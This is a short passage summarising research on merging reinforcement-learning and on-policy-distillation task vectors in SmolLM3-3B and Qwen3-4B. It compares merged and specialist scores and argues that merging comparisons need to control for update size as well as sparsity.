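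Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Task Vector Is an Island*, found that the same merging rule can give different results in different model families. They added the changes from reinforcement learning at full size, then compared the merged model's average score with the average the specialists achieved on their own tasks. On SmolLM3-3B, with three tasks, the merged model scored slightly higher than the specialists (32.5 versus 31.9). On Qwen3-4B, with five tasks, it scored lower (54.8 versus 57.2), mostly because its score on science questions was 35.9, compared with the specialist's 45.0, although coding improved.

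They also trained models by on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and a teacher model scores each token. The students did slightly worse than their reinforcement-learning teachers before merging, but in all eight comparisons their changes lost less performance or gained more when merged. For mathematics and coding on SmolLM3, the students' changes were sparser in BF16 than the teachers' and only 60–69% as long, so either property could have helped. The supervised and reinforcement-learning changes that Yuan, Xiao and colleagues merged differed in size far more than this. Comparisons of how well sparse and dense changes merge therefore need to control for size as well as density.
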